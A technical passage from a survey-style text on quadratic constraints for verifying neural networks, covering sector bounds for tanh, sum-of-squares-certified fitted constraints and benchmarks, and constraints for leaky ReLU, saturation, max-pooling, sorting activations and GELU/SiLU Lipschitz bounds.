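2 − f = ¼(4 − x²) + ½w(x − w) + ¼(x − w − 2)² + ¼w².

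### Several sectors with different centres

A sector centred at another point of the curve removes the zero function. Write a = tanh(1) ≈ 0.762. Because tanh has slopes in [0, 1], it lies in the sector [0, 1] around (1, a), and this sector improves the bound:

2 − a − f = ¼(4 − x²) + (w − a)(x − 1 − w + a) + ¼(x − 2w + 2a − 2)².

So f ≤ 2 − tanh(1) ≈ 1.238, which removes about four fifths of the excess over the true maximum. The same kind of proof with any centre c between 0 and 1 gives the bound 2 − tanh(c), which tightens as c increases.

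The table shows what each description of tanh allows. The last description adds two of the global offset sectors derived earlier, centred at v = 1 and v = −1, each with slopes [0, 0.82].

| v | Sector [0, 1] | With 1 − w² ≥ 0 | With sectors centred at ±1 | tanh(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.352 to 0.468 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 to 1 | 0.964 |
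| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 to 1 | 1.000 |

Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate the idea with three sectors. Newton and Papachristodoulou use two, one on each side of the origin, and fit them to the neuron's interval. They centre the right sector at a point on the right half of the curve. Its upper line is tangent to the curve at a second point, and its lower line meets the curve at the upper end of the interval. The left sector is centred at the opposite point. On [−3, 3] with centres at ±1, the lower slope of the right sector rises from 0 to about 0.117, and the allowed outputs at v = 2 narrow to between 0.878 and 1.

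Using two sectors requires twice as many inequalities as using one. In their paper on feedback loops, Newton and Papachristodoulou suggest using two for neurons with wide intervals, where a single local sector is loosest.

Adding more sectors helps only up to a limit, because of the same averaging that loosened the ReLU relaxation. The points (−20, −1) and (1.9, 0.956) on the graph of tanh, with weights 0.087 and 0.913, average to about (0, 0.787). So if all we know about a neuron is that its input v lies in [−20, 20], no list of quadratic constraints can exclude an output of 0.787 at v = 0. On [−1, 1], the corresponding output is 0.055. Knowing each neuron's own interval therefore helps even with a good list of constraints.

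### Fitting quadratics to samples

Sectors are only one kind of quadratic inequality. The most general one in v and w is

q(v, w) = c₁v² + c₂w² + c₃vw + c₄v + c₅w + c₆ ≥ 0,

whose boundary can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola as well as a pair of lines. In May 2026, Khalife and colleagues proposed to let an optimiser choose the six coefficients and then to prove that the result holds on the whole curve.

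For the first stage, they cut the domain into overlapping pieces and fit one or more quadratics to each. A fit uses three sets of sample points: points on the piece of the curve in question, points spread over the whole curve, and points off the curve that the constraint should exclude. The coefficients solve the convex problem

minimise (ρ/2)|c|² + λ₁Σξ + λ₂Σζ + λ₃Ση

subject to q ≥ γ − ξ at the points on the piece, q ≥ γ − ζ at the points on the whole curve, and q ≤ −γ + η at the points off the curve.

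The nonnegative numbers ξ, ζ and η let the fit miss some points with a penalty, and γ is a safety margin. This is the same kind of problem as training a soft-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes of points.

Khalife and colleagues fitted constraints for tanh on [−20, 20], using 5,000 samples along the whole curve. On the negative side, they fitted upper bounds for the curve on [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0], and lower bounds on [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5]. Because tanh is odd, replacing (v, w) by (−v, −w) turns these four constraints into four more for the positive side. Adding 1 − w² ≥ 0 gives nine constraints in total.

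### Proving the fitted constraints

A fit says nothing about the points between the samples, and it may even violate some of the samples, so each candidate needs a proof. The tool is a sum-of-squares certificate. To show that q ≥ 0 wherever g₁, …, gₘ are nonnegative, a semidefinite program looks for polynomials σ₁, …, σₘ, each a sum of squares, such that

q − σ₁g₁ − … − σₘgₘ

is also a sum of squares. This is the S-procedure with polynomials in place of constant multipliers. A certificate of this kind needs a polynomial description of the curve, which tanh does not have. Khalife and colleagues therefore replace the curve with a thin band around a polynomial p:

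p(v) − ε ≤ w ≤ p(v) + ε,

where ε is a proven limit on |tanh(v) − p(v)|. If q is nonnegative on the band, it is nonnegative on the curve inside it.

Khalife and colleagues use ten bands. On [−20, −6] and [6, 20] the polynomial is a constant, which is enough because tanh(6) is within 0.000013 of 1. Eight polynomials of degree seven cover the intervals between the breakpoints 0, ±1, ±2.5, ±4 and ±6. The error limits come from the standard interpolation remainder formula and include the rounding of the coefficients. A candidate passes only if it has a certificate on every band. They also checked the family with Frama-C, a program-verification tool, but leave floating-point errors in their own procedure to future work.

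Because of the band, a constraint that touches the curve fails the test even if it is true. For example, w(v − w) is zero at the origin but equals −ε² at the band point (0, ε). Every useful constraint that passes must be strictly positive along the whole curve, so its constant multiplier in a stability proof must be zero. The family suits questions about sets of inputs, but it cannot replace offset sectors in a proof that a system converges to its equilibrium.

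Samples can also be used to prove an error bound. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) approximates an activation by a quadratic function of v and uses derivatives to bound the error between sample points. The derivative of tanh lies in [0, 1], so if the quadratic's derivative does too, their difference changes by at most 0.001 between samples 0.001 apart. Spacing the samples closely enough bounds the error to any desired precision.

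### The benchmark on random networks

Khalife and colleagues tested the nine constraints by using them to compute upper and lower bounds on each output of tanh networks with random weights, two outputs, and every input between −1 and 1. They varied the number of inputs (10, 20 or 40), hidden layers (2, 4 or 6) and neurons per layer (16, 32 or 64), and generated 100 networks for each of the 27 combinations.

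They ran the same semidefinite program with the generic description, one sector and 1 − w² ≥ 0, and compared both with three other tools:

- α-CROWN, the linear-bound tool from the ACAS Xu comparison, encloses each activation between two straight lines. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) shows typical lines for tanh: where the curve bends upward, on the negative side, the chord lies above it and the tangent at the midpoint below.
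- NNV tracks star sets, which are linear images of a region described by linear inequalities.
- CORA tracks zonotopes, which are linear images of a box.

The generic description gave output intervals 38.7 to 94.8 per cent wider than the nine constraints did, depending on the architecture. The next table shows how much wider each method's intervals were for eight of the 27 architectures. A minus sign means they were narrower.

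| Inputs | Layers × neurons | Generic | α-CROWN | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 16 | +72.4% | −1.5% | +35.7% | +15.8% |
| 10 | 6 × 16 | +94.7% | −24.5% | +57.2% | +10.7% |
| 10 | 2 × 64 | +87.7% | +2.0% | +68.8% | +25.1% |
| 10 | 6 × 64 | +87.7% | +10.1% | +82.8% | +22.4% |
| 40 | 2 × 16 | +38.7% | +2.6% | +35.5% | +15.7% |
| 40 | 6 × 16 | +93.3% | −13.8% | +61.4% | +10.0% |
| 40 | 2 × 64 | +73.0% | +18.7% | +65.4% | +22.7% |
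| 40 | 6 × 64 | +84.4% | +24.8% | +87.6% | +29.1% |

Across all 27 architectures, NNV's intervals were 35.5 to 103.8 per cent wider than those from the nine constraints, and CORA's were 10.0 to 36.4 per cent wider. Only α-CROWN sometimes produced narrower intervals than the constraints. With 16 neurons per layer, its intervals were 7.9 per cent narrower on average, and the difference was largest in the deepest networks. With 64 neurons per layer, its intervals were wider at every depth and input size, by up to 26.6 per cent.

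In all eight rows, the generic description did worse than both α-CROWN and CORA. A semidefinite program therefore does not guarantee tight bounds for tanh, and in these tests its advantage depended on the constraints it used.

The nine constraints are expensive. These are the average times in seconds for all four bounds of a network with 40 inputs:

| Layers × neurons | Nine constraints | Generic | α-CROWN | NNV | CORA |
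|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 1.65 | 0.43 | 3.80 | 0.34 | 0.012 |
| 6 × 16 | 6.29 | 0.84 | 22.44 | 1.55 | 0.028 |
| 2 × 64 | 17.67 | 2.55 | 3.29 | 1.79 | 0.040 |
| 6 × 64 | 378.0 | 17.6 | 21.7 | 22.3 | 0.123 |

The time for the nine constraints grew 21-fold from 128 to 384 neurons. On the largest networks, CORA took about a three-thousandth as long as the nine constraints, but its intervals were 29 per cent wider. α-CROWN's times are not directly comparable with the others because it ran on a cloud machine with a graphics processor, while the other methods ran on a desktop computer.

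### What the benchmark leaves open

The generic description is a weak baseline because it contains no slope constraints between neurons and no second sector. Khalife and colleagues count one multiplier per constraint, which gives two per neuron for the generic description and nine for their own family. Neither count includes one for the neuron's own interval. A local sector for each neuron, which *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* still used in late 2025, would have been a fairer baseline for judging whether fitted quadratics are worth the extra multipliers. The widths are also only relative to one another, so without the true output ranges they don't show how much conservatism remains.

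Random weights are another limitation, because they lack the structure that training gives a network. The paper's one trained tanh network, a flight controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, suggests that this difference matters. It has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. Khalife and colleagues bounded its outputs in 360 directions, and their bounds were on average 6.4 per cent tighter than NNV's and 1.2 per cent tighter than α-CROWN's. On random networks with the same hidden layers, NNV's intervals were 65 to 69 per cent wider than theirs. The two measures are not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

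The run times also differ. The controller took about 0.08 seconds per direction, or 28.5 seconds in total. The random networks with the same hidden layers took 10.8 seconds with 10 inputs and 17.7 seconds with 40, or 2.7 and 4.4 seconds per bound. Khalife and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the method's run time on trained networks is uncertain.

### Choosing an activation that has an exact description

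A designer who has not yet trained the network can avoid the problem by using a different activation. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose

w = cv/√(1 + (cv)²)

with c = 1.171. Like tanh, this function is smooth, odd and increasing, and it levels off at −1 and 1. Unlike tanh, it satisfies a polynomial equation, and two conditions describe it exactly:

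w²(1 + (cv)²) = (cv)²,  vw ≥ 0.

The equation has degree four, which suits the sum-of-squares programs that Detailleur and colleagues use for stability proofs. Adding one variable per neuron, s = 1/√(1 + (cv)²), lowers the degree to two, and the conditions become w = cvs, w² + s² = 1 and s ≥ 0.

For a network already trained with tanh, Detailleur and colleagues model tanh as the new function plus an unknown error δ with δ² ≤ Δ. With c = 1.171, the largest difference between the two functions is about 0.0444, near v = ±0.43 and v = ±2, so Δ = 0.002 is enough. This description holds for all v and needs no intervals from earlier layers. Like the fitted constraints, however, it allows a range of outputs at the equilibrium, so it cannot be used to prove that the system stays there. Detailleur and colleagues leave a closer study of the approximate version to a later paper.

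They note that variants of the function can also stand in for the logistic sigmoid and for arctan. Arctan has slopes in [0, 1] and outputs between −π/2 and π/2, so the sector, the bound and the shifted sectors also apply to it, with different constants. Softsign, w = v/(1 + |v|), is easier to handle because it satisfies the quadratic equation w(1 + v) = v for v ≥ 0 and w(1 − v) = v for v ≤ 0. A softsign neuron therefore has an exact quadratic description if its pre-activation never changes sign, but neither equation holds throughout if the pre-activation can take either sign.

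## Leaky ReLU, saturation, max-pooling and sorting activations

Several common activations are ReLU in other coordinates, and their constraints follow from ReLU's by substitution. Suppose that linear maps turn a function F into a function G:

G(v) = A₀v + A₁F(A₂v).

If A₁ is invertible, solving for F gives F(A₂v) = A₁⁻¹(w − A₀v), where w = G(v). Replacing the input of F with A₂v and its output with A₁⁻¹(w − A₀v) therefore turns every quadratic constraint on F into one on G. Vahedi Noori and colleagues state this as a lemma and add that, if A₂ is also invertible, every quadratic constraint on G arises this way. If A₂ is not invertible, the substitution still gives valid constraints but may miss some. Constant shifts work the same way if the vector includes the entry 1, as in the earlier conversion between tanh and the sigmoid.

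### Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU has slope α for negative inputs and slope β for positive ones, with α < β. Its usual form has β = 1 and a small positive α. Since w = αv + (β − α)·ReLU(v), the ReLU output is r = (w − αv)/(β − α). Putting this into the three exact ReLU conditions gives:

| ReLU | Leaky ReLU | With α = 0.1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | w ≥ αv | w ≥ 0.1v |
| r ≥ v | w ≥ βv | w ≥ v |
| r(v − r) = 0 | (w − αv)(βv − w) = 0 | (w − 0.1v)(v − w) = 0 |

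At v = −2, the equation allows w = −0.2 or w = −2, and the first inequality rules out −2. The equation is the sector constraint with "≥" replaced by "=", so its multiplier may have either sign.

Constraints between neurons need the same substitution of wᵢ − αvᵢ for wᵢ. Two ReLU neurons satisfy w₁w₂ ≥ 0, but two leaky ReLU neurons with α = 0.1 and inputs 1 and −1 output 1 and −0.1, whose product is negative. The correct constraint for leaky ReLU is (w₁ − αv₁)(w₂ − αv₂) ≥ 0.

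The complete set of constraints for ReLU also carries over. In the test for each sign pattern D, the block ½(I + D), which produces the ReLU outputs, becomes αD + ½(β − α)(I + D). For a single neuron, av² + 2bvw + cw² ≥ 0 is valid exactly when

a + 2bα + cα² ≥ 0 and a + 2bβ + cβ² ≥ 0.

For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 1, w² − 0.01v² ≥ 0 passes both tests, with values 0 and 0.99. This inequality means that the output's magnitude is at least a tenth of the input's, which is false for ReLU.

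The substitution is an invertible change of variables, so it cannot change the optimum of a semidefinite program. Treating a leaky ReLU network directly therefore gives the same bound as rewriting it as a ReLU network with extra linear connections. Setting α = −1 and β = 1 gives the absolute value, with the conditions w ≥ −v, w ≥ v and w² = v². The absolute value appears again below in the sorting activations.

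### Saturation and the dead zone

A controller may command more than a motor or valve can deliver. Saturation models this limit by clipping the command v to [−1, 1], which gives the delivered value w = sat(v). Control engineers often work with the part that is cut off, the dead zone q = v − sat(v), which is zero for |v| ≤ 1. At v = 3, w = 1 and q = 2.

Saturation and the dead zone both lie in the sector [0, 1], and their sector inequalities are the same, wq ≥ 0. Replacing saturation with the dead zone is another invertible substitution, so it adds no information. It is useful in practice because the dead zone is zero for small commands, which leaves a purely linear system.

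The three inequalities that describe saturation exactly are

1 − w² ≥ 0,  q(w − 1) ≥ 0,  q(w + 1) ≥ 0.

If −1 < w < 1, the last two inequalities imply q = 0, so w = v. If w = 1, the last inequality gives q ≥ 0, so v ≥ 1. Similarly, w = −1 gives v ≤ −1. The last two inequalities are offset [0, 1] sector constraints centred at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Little of this survives in a stability proof for a machine that rests at v = 0. The bound 1 − w² ≥ 0 drops out, as it did for tanh. The other two, with multipliers a and b, add up to

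(a + b)·qw + (b − a)·q.

Nothing else in the proof can balance a term linear in q, so a = b, and only the global sector condition wq ≥ 0 remains.

Multipliers that depend on the state avoid this. Let s be any number between −1 and 1, and give the two corner inequalities the weights (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, which are then nonnegative. The sum is

q(w − s) ≥ 0.

The number s may be a linear function Hx of the machine's state x, as long as |Hx| ≤ 1 in the region under study. Control engineers call this the generalised sector condition, which comes from the work of Sophie Tarbouriech and João Manoel Gomes da Silva Jr. on saturating actuators. The condition has no constant terms and holds with equality at rest.

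With s = κv, the condition becomes the local sector [κ, 1] for saturation, valid for |v| ≤ 1/κ. In the earlier clipped-controller example, x⁺ = 1.5x − sat(1.5x), so the next state is q. Taking s = x/r for |x| ≤ r gives |x⁺| ≤ (1.5 − 1/r)|x|, the same factor as with the single local sector.

When the state has several components, the condition is more general than a local sector because Hx need not be a multiple of the command. For example, suppose the command is v = x₁ + 4x₂. The local sector [½, 1] holds only for |v| ≤ 2, which excludes the state (1, 1), where v = 5. With s = Hx = ½x₁, the condition holds whenever |x₁| ≤ 2, however large x₂ is. At (1, 1) its left-hand side is 4 · (1 − ½) = 2. After a change of variables, a semidefinite program can find H together with the rest of the proof.

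Khalife and colleagues applied their sampling method to saturation on [−5, 5]. They fitted one constraint to the saturated branch and one to the corner on the negative side, then mirrored both and added 1 − w² ≥ 0, for a total of five. Because saturation is piecewise linear, they could verify the constraints on the exact graph, without the thin band that tanh required. They repeated the check in the proof assistant Rocq.

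They tested the five constraints on a model of an active car suspension with one uncertain parameter and an actuator that delivers at most 100 N. The goal was to find the smallest ellipsoid of states that the system never leaves, and they compared the result with the one from a locally tightened sector on the dead zone. The ellipsoid from the five constraints lies inside the one from the sector. The objective value, −log det, fell from 14.60 to 9.71 once they projected out the auxiliary variables of the analysis. If the logarithm is natural, the volume is about 11.5 times smaller.

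The switch from dead zone to saturation cannot explain the improvement, since it is only a change of variables. However, the comparison did not include the three exact inequalities, so it is unclear how much the fitted constraints improve on them. The task also suits fitted constraints because it does not require a proof of convergence.

### Max-pooling

Image networks often shrink an image by replacing each small window of values with its largest one. This is max-pooling. For a window of two, w = max(v₁, v₂) = v₂ + ReLU(v₁ − v₂), and the ReLU conditions become

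w ≥ v₁,  w ≥ v₂,  (w − v₁)(w − v₂) = 0.

The output is at least as large as each input and equals one of them, so the description is exact. Doubled and in the order (v₁, v₂, w), the equation has the matrix

```
[  0   1  -1 ]
[  1   0  -1 ]
[ -1  -1   2 ]
```

With three inputs, the corresponding equation is the cubic (w − v₁)(w − v₂)(w − v₃) = 0. The product of only two factors need not be zero, since inputs (3, 1, 0) give w = 3 and (w − v₂)(w − v₃) = 6.

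No finite list of quadratic inequalities in w and the inputs describes the maximum of three or more numbers exactly. Suppose one did, with each inequality written as q ≥ 0. Where v₃ is the largest input, the graph is a piece of the plane w = v₃, and every point just above it violates some inequality. Since the list is finite, one of its quadratics must exclude such points and also vanish on the whole plane, so it equals (w − v₃)·ℓ with ℓ affine. Where v₁ or v₂ is the largest input, w − v₃ is positive except at ties, so ℓ must be nonnegative. Therefore ℓ is a sum of the gaps w − vᵢ with nonnegative coefficients, plus a nonnegative constant. But then (w − v₃)·ℓ is also nonnegative above the graph, so it excludes no points there, a contradiction.

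Quadratic constraints can still help. Write aᵢ = w − vᵢ for the gaps, which are nonnegative and include at least one zero. For three inputs,

a₁² + a₂² + a₃² ≥ 2(a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃),

because when one gap is zero the inequality says that the square of the difference of the other two is nonnegative. If all inputs are 0, it forces w = 0. For inputs (0, −1, −2) it allows w up to about 0.155, whereas the conditions w ≥ vᵢ set no upper limit at all.

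An exact description needs extra variables. The maximum of three inputs is max(u, v₃), where u = max(v₁, v₂), and the exact description above applies to each of these two-input maximums. A window of n inputs takes n − 1 two-input maximums and n − 2 extra variables, so a 2 × 2 window takes three maximums and two extra variables.

Lipschitz certificates need constraints on differences. For two inputs, the slope constraint for the ReLU becomes

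(Δw − Δv₁)(Δv₂ − Δw) ≥ 0,

so the change in the output lies between the changes in the inputs.

*LipKernel* (Pauli et al.) treats a convolution, its activations and the pooling layer that follows as one block, and describes the pooling only by its Lipschitz constant ρₚ. In the matrix inequality for the block, pooling changes the entry 2Λ − X to 2Λ − ρₚ²X, where X is the matrix that measures the size of output differences. For non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows, ρₚ is 1 for max-pooling and ½ for average pooling. If the window moves one pixel at a time, a single pixel can be the maximum of four windows, so ρₚ for max-pooling rises to 2.

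The condition for max-pooling also requires X to be diagonal. A layer usually produces several images, called channels, and pooling acts on each separately. Suppose two channels have a window of two positions, with the maximum at the first position in channel 1 and at the second in channel 2. If each maximum rises by 1, the input differences at the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their sizes add up to X₁₁ + X₂₂. The output difference is (1, 1), with size X₁₁ + X₂₂ + 2X₁₂, which is larger if X₁₂ is positive. If the second maximum falls by 1 instead, the output difference is larger if X₁₂ is negative, so X₁₂ must be zero. Averaging applies the same linear map to every channel, so it permits any X.

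Describing max-pooling by its Lipschitz constant alone loses information. If both inputs of a two-input window receive the same signal x, the output is x, so the true Lipschitz constant from x to the output is 1. The Lipschitz constant of the maximum only guarantees |Δw| ≤ √2·|Δx|, while the constraint that Δw lies between Δv₁ and Δv₂ gives |Δw| ≤ |Δx|.

### Activations that sort

Some activations act on groups of neurons. MaxMin replaces a pair (v₁, v₂) with its maximum and minimum. GroupSort divides a layer into groups and sorts each one. The Householder activation uses a unit vector h for each group. It keeps the group's input v unchanged if hᵀv ≥ 0 and otherwise reflects it to v − 2(hᵀv)h. With h = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two entries, which gives MaxMin.

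Wherever these functions are differentiable, their derivative is a permutation or a reflection, so gradients keep their length when they pass through the activation during training. Designers value this property in networks that must have a small Lipschitz constant.

A scalar slope restriction does not apply, because each output depends on several inputs. If a MaxMin pair changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), the outputs change from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The first neuron then has Δv₁ = 0 and Δw₁ = 1, so its chord has infinite slope. Summing the inequalities over the neurons gives a valid constraint for softmax but not for MaxMin, since Δwᵀ(Δv − Δw) = −1 in this example.

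Sums and differences give a better description of MaxMin. Sorting a pair preserves its sum and replaces the difference by its absolute value:

w₁ + w₂ = v₁ + v₂,  w₁ − w₂ = |v₁ − v₂|.

Together with the exact conditions for the absolute value, this describes MaxMin exactly. Between two runs, Δw₁ + Δw₂ = Δv₁ + Δv₂ and |Δw₁ − Δw₂| ≤ |Δv₁ − Δv₂|. The Householder activation has the same structure, since it preserves the part of v perpendicular to h and replaces hᵀv by |hᵀv|.

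For larger groups, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, use two properties of sorting. One is that it preserves the sum of the group. The other is that it has Lipschitz constant 1. Sorting changes neither |v|² nor |ṽ|², and the inner product of two lists is largest when both are in the same order, so the sorted lists are at least as close together as the originals. The constraint for a group is

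ΔvᵀTΔv − ΔwᵀTΔw ≥ 0,  T = λI + γJ,

where J is the matrix of ones. The multiplier λ must be nonnegative. The multiplier γ may have either sign, because ΔvᵀJΔv is the squared change of the sum, which is equal on both sides. For Householder, I − hhᵀ takes the place of J.

For one hidden layer, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is then √ρ for the smallest ρ with

W₀ᵀTW₀ ⪯ ρI and W₁ᵀW₁ ⪯ T,

where A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue. Consider a MaxMin pair with inputs x + b₁ and x + b₂ and network output w₁ − w₂. This output is always |b₁ − b₂|, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0. With λ = 2 and γ = −1,

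```
T  =  [  1  -1 ]
      [ -1   1 ]
```

which equals W₁ᵀW₁, and W₀ᵀTW₀ = 0. The bound is exact. Without γ the best bound is 2, the product of the norms.

For groups of three or more, the two properties do not fully describe sorting. If the inputs change by (1, 0, −1), the constraints allow the outputs to change by (2, −1, −1)/√3, which has the same sum and the same length. Its first entry is about 1.155, but sorting never changes an output by more than the largest input change, which here is 1.

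The full lemma of Pauli and colleagues contains further terms that mix the sums of the inputs and outputs. These terms can be combined to give any multiple of (ΣΔv − ΣΔw)², which is zero. Pauli and colleagues drop them in their implementation and state that this does not change the result for feedforward networks, but it can. For example, suppose four neurons, in two MaxMin pairs, all receive x plus a bias, and the output is w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − w₄. The output is constant because each pair preserves its sum.

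Without the mixed terms, T has a separate block for each pair. The vector z = (1, 1, −1, −1) then gives zᵀTz = W₀ᵀTW₀, because changing the sign of a whole block has no effect. But W₁ᵀW₁ ⪯ T requires zᵀTz ≥ 16, so the bound cannot be below 4. With the mixed terms it is 0. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the amounts by which the output sums of the two pairs deviate from their input sums, the proof is

2z₁² + 2z₂² − (z₁ − z₂)² = (z₁ + z₂)² ≥ 0.

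For constraints on a single evaluation, Vahedi Noori and colleagues give the complete set for one Householder group, without the constant entry 1. With R = I − 2hhᵀ, a matrix M gives a valid constraint exactly when the two matrices

```
[ I ]ᵀ   [ I ]          [ I ]ᵀ   [ I ]
[ I ]  M [ I ]   and    [ R ]  M [ R ]
```

have no negative eigenvalues. ReLU required copositive matrices, but here ordinary eigenvalue conditions suffice. Each formula for the activation applies on a half-space, a quadratic form has the same value at v and −v, and one of these two points always lies in the half-space. They conjecture that a similar method works for several groups. The conditions would have to be more complicated, though. With two groups, (h₁ᵀw₁)(h₂ᵀw₂) ≥ 0 is valid only because both factors are absolute values, so copositivity returns.

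### Which ReLU rewriting loses the constant of 1

MaxMin can also be built from ReLUs, which would make the ordinary slope constraints of LipSDP available. Pauli and colleagues tried this and found it too conservative even to recover the fact that MaxMin has Lipschitz constant 1. They use two ReLUs,

r₁ = ReLU(v₁ − v₂),  r₂ = ReLU(v₂ − v₁),
w₁ = v₂ + r₁,  w₂ = v₂ − r₂,

and report ρ = 2, a bound of √2 ≈ 1.414.

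Their figure is correct for this rewriting. Write d = v₁ − v₂. The proof of the upper bound is the identity

2|Δv|² − |Δw|² = 2Δr₁(Δd − Δr₁) + 2Δr₂(−Δd − Δr₂) + (Δv₁ − Δr₁)² + (Δv₁ + Δr₂)².

No smaller bound is possible with these constraints. When Δv = (1, 0), they allow Δr₁ = 1 and Δr₂ = −1, which gives Δw = (1, 1), a vector of length √2. The real ReLUs cannot both change by this much, because r₁ − r₂ = d at every input and so Δr₁ − Δr₂ = Δd = 1. The slope constraints apply to each ReLU separately and do not enforce this equation.

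A rewriting with one shared ReLU does not have this problem:

r = ReLU(v₁ − v₂),  w₁ = v₂ + r,  w₂ = v₁ − r.

Expanding the squares gives

|Δv|² − |Δw|² = 2Δr(Δd − Δr) ≥ 0,

so the slope constraint for r is the Lipschitz property of MaxMin, and LipSDP returns exactly 1. Householder works in the same way, with w = v + 2h·ReLU(−hᵀv). The loss is therefore a consequence of using two ReLUs where one is enough.

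The shared ReLU is also at least as good inside a larger network. Substituting its formulas for w₁ and w₂ into any certificate built on the new MaxMin constraints turns the λ term into a slope constraint on r and makes all the sum terms zero. Substituting r₂ = r₁ − d into a certificate with two ReLUs merges the two slope constraints into one. Both substitutions give a valid certificate for the shared form with the same ρ, so ordinary slope constraints are enough for MaxMin and Householder. The new constraints still have the advantages that they cover sorting in larger groups directly and, without the mixed terms, split into one small condition per layer.

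Vahedi Noori and colleagues write the Householder activation using several ReLUs that all receive the same input −hᵀv. If only the sum of their outputs enters w, the repetition adds no conservatism. But the transfer lemma requires an invertible A₁, which makes the copies enter w differently. For MaxMin, slope constraints on the separate copies then allow one copy's output to change while the other's stays fixed, and the Lipschitz bound rises above 1.

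### Bounds for trained MaxMin networks

Pauli and colleagues compared the methods on MaxMin networks that they had trained on deliberately perturbed images of handwritten digits. The networks classify digits with more than 96 per cent accuracy. The table gives bounds on the Lipschitz constant for some of them. The first column of numbers gives a lower bound, the largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs.

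| Layers × units | Sampled lower bound | New constraints | Two ReLUs per pair | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 2 × 64 | 63.35 | 73.77 | 74.31 | 83.98 |
| 5 × 64 | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
| 8 × 64 | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 18 × 64 | 523.85 | 22,842 | none reported | 84,384 |

For the smallest network, a search over every way the pairs can be ordered gave an upper bound of 22.02, and the new constraints come within 3 per cent of it. In the five- and eight-layer networks, the two-ReLU version is looser than the product of norms. The product uses the correct constant of 1 for MaxMin, while the two-ReLU constraints can lose up to a factor of √2 at every activation layer.

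Computing the bound with the new constraints was also faster on deep networks, taking 116 seconds instead of 1,426 for eight layers of 64 units. With 18 layers, however, the new bound is about 44 times the sampled value. Sampling may miss the steepest region, so the bound may be closer to the true value than that ratio suggests.

They also bounded how much one output score can change when every pixel may change by a limited amount. The version with two ReLUs gave the tighter bound in two of these cases, with 870.8 against 885.89 for two layers of 64 units and 1,033.1 against 1,058.8 for two layers of 128. The missing mixed terms probably explain this. A large enough multiple of (ΣΔv − ΣΔw)² forces the sums to agree, so the full set of constraints is as strong as the shared ReLU, which is never looser than two separate ones.

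## GELU and SiLU: smooth activations that are not monotone

GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU, common in the transformers behind today's language models. Each multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1:

GELU(v) = v·Φ(v),  SiLU(v) = v·σ(v),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most v, and σ is the sigmoid. SiLU also goes by the name Swish.

Both functions are negative for negative inputs. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.170 at v ≈ −0.752, and SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.278 at v ≈ −1.278. Each function approaches zero as v → −∞ and decreases as v increases to the left of its minimum. For example, GELU falls from −0.046 at v = −2 to −0.159 at v = −1.

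Fazlyab and colleagues built LipSDP on the view that activations are gradients of convex functions. The derivative of a convex function never decreases, but GELU and SiLU decrease on some negative inputs, so they do not fit this view.

### The sector of ReLU, but wider slopes

The ratio GELU(v)/v is Φ(v), and SiLU(v)/v is σ(v). Both ratios increase from 0 to 1 as v goes from −∞ to ∞, so both functions lie in the sector [0, 1] at the origin, like ReLU. A proof that uses only this sector also applies to GELU and SiLU. For example, the earlier bound of 1 for a neuron with pre-activation 2x − 1 also holds for GELU, for which the true maximum is 0.841.

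The slopes go beyond this range. The derivative of GELU is

GELU′(v) = Φ(v) + v·φ(v),

where φ is now the normal density. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, differentiate once more and get φ(v)(2 − v²), so the steepest points are at v = ±√2. At √2 the slope is 0.921 + 0.208 ≈ 1.129. Because Φ(−v) = 1 − Φ(v), the slopes at v and −v add up to 1, and the slope at −√2 is about −0.129. For SiLU the largest slope is ½ + v/4 at the solution of v·tanh(v/2) = 2, which is v ≈ 2.399.

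| | Sector at the origin | Slope range |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| GELU | [0, 1] | [−0.129, 1.129] |
| SiLU | [0, 1] | [−0.100, 1.100] |

The agreement with ReLU holds only for the sector at the origin. In a network with biases, a neuron usually rests elsewhere, and its offset sector can be wider. For GELU resting at v* = 1, the chord from v* to v ≈ 1.65 has slope 1.119, so the global offset sector is about [0, 1.12]. At v* = −1, it is about [−0.12, 1].

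A certificate can be false if it assumes the wrong slope range. Between 1 and 2, GELU rises from 0.841 to 1.954, so Δv = 1, Δw ≈ 1.113 and Δw(Δv − Δw) ≈ −0.126, which violates the constraint for slopes in [0, 1]. Published slope limits can also be wrong. *LAWS* (2026), a preprint on caching neural-network computations, gives 1.083 as the largest slope of GELU, but that is the slope at v = 1. In a bound that multiplies this slope over 12 layers, the error would make the result 39 per cent too small.

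### What the wider slopes cost

Take one GELU neuron with unit weights. With α ≈ −0.129 and β ≈ 1.129, α + β is exactly 1 and −2αβ ≈ 0.291, so the matrix of the Lipschitz inequality for one hidden layer is

```
[ 0.291λ - ρ      λ    ]
[     λ        1 - 2λ  ]
```

It has no positive eigenvalue when λ > ½ and

ρ ≥ 0.291λ + λ²/(2λ − 1).

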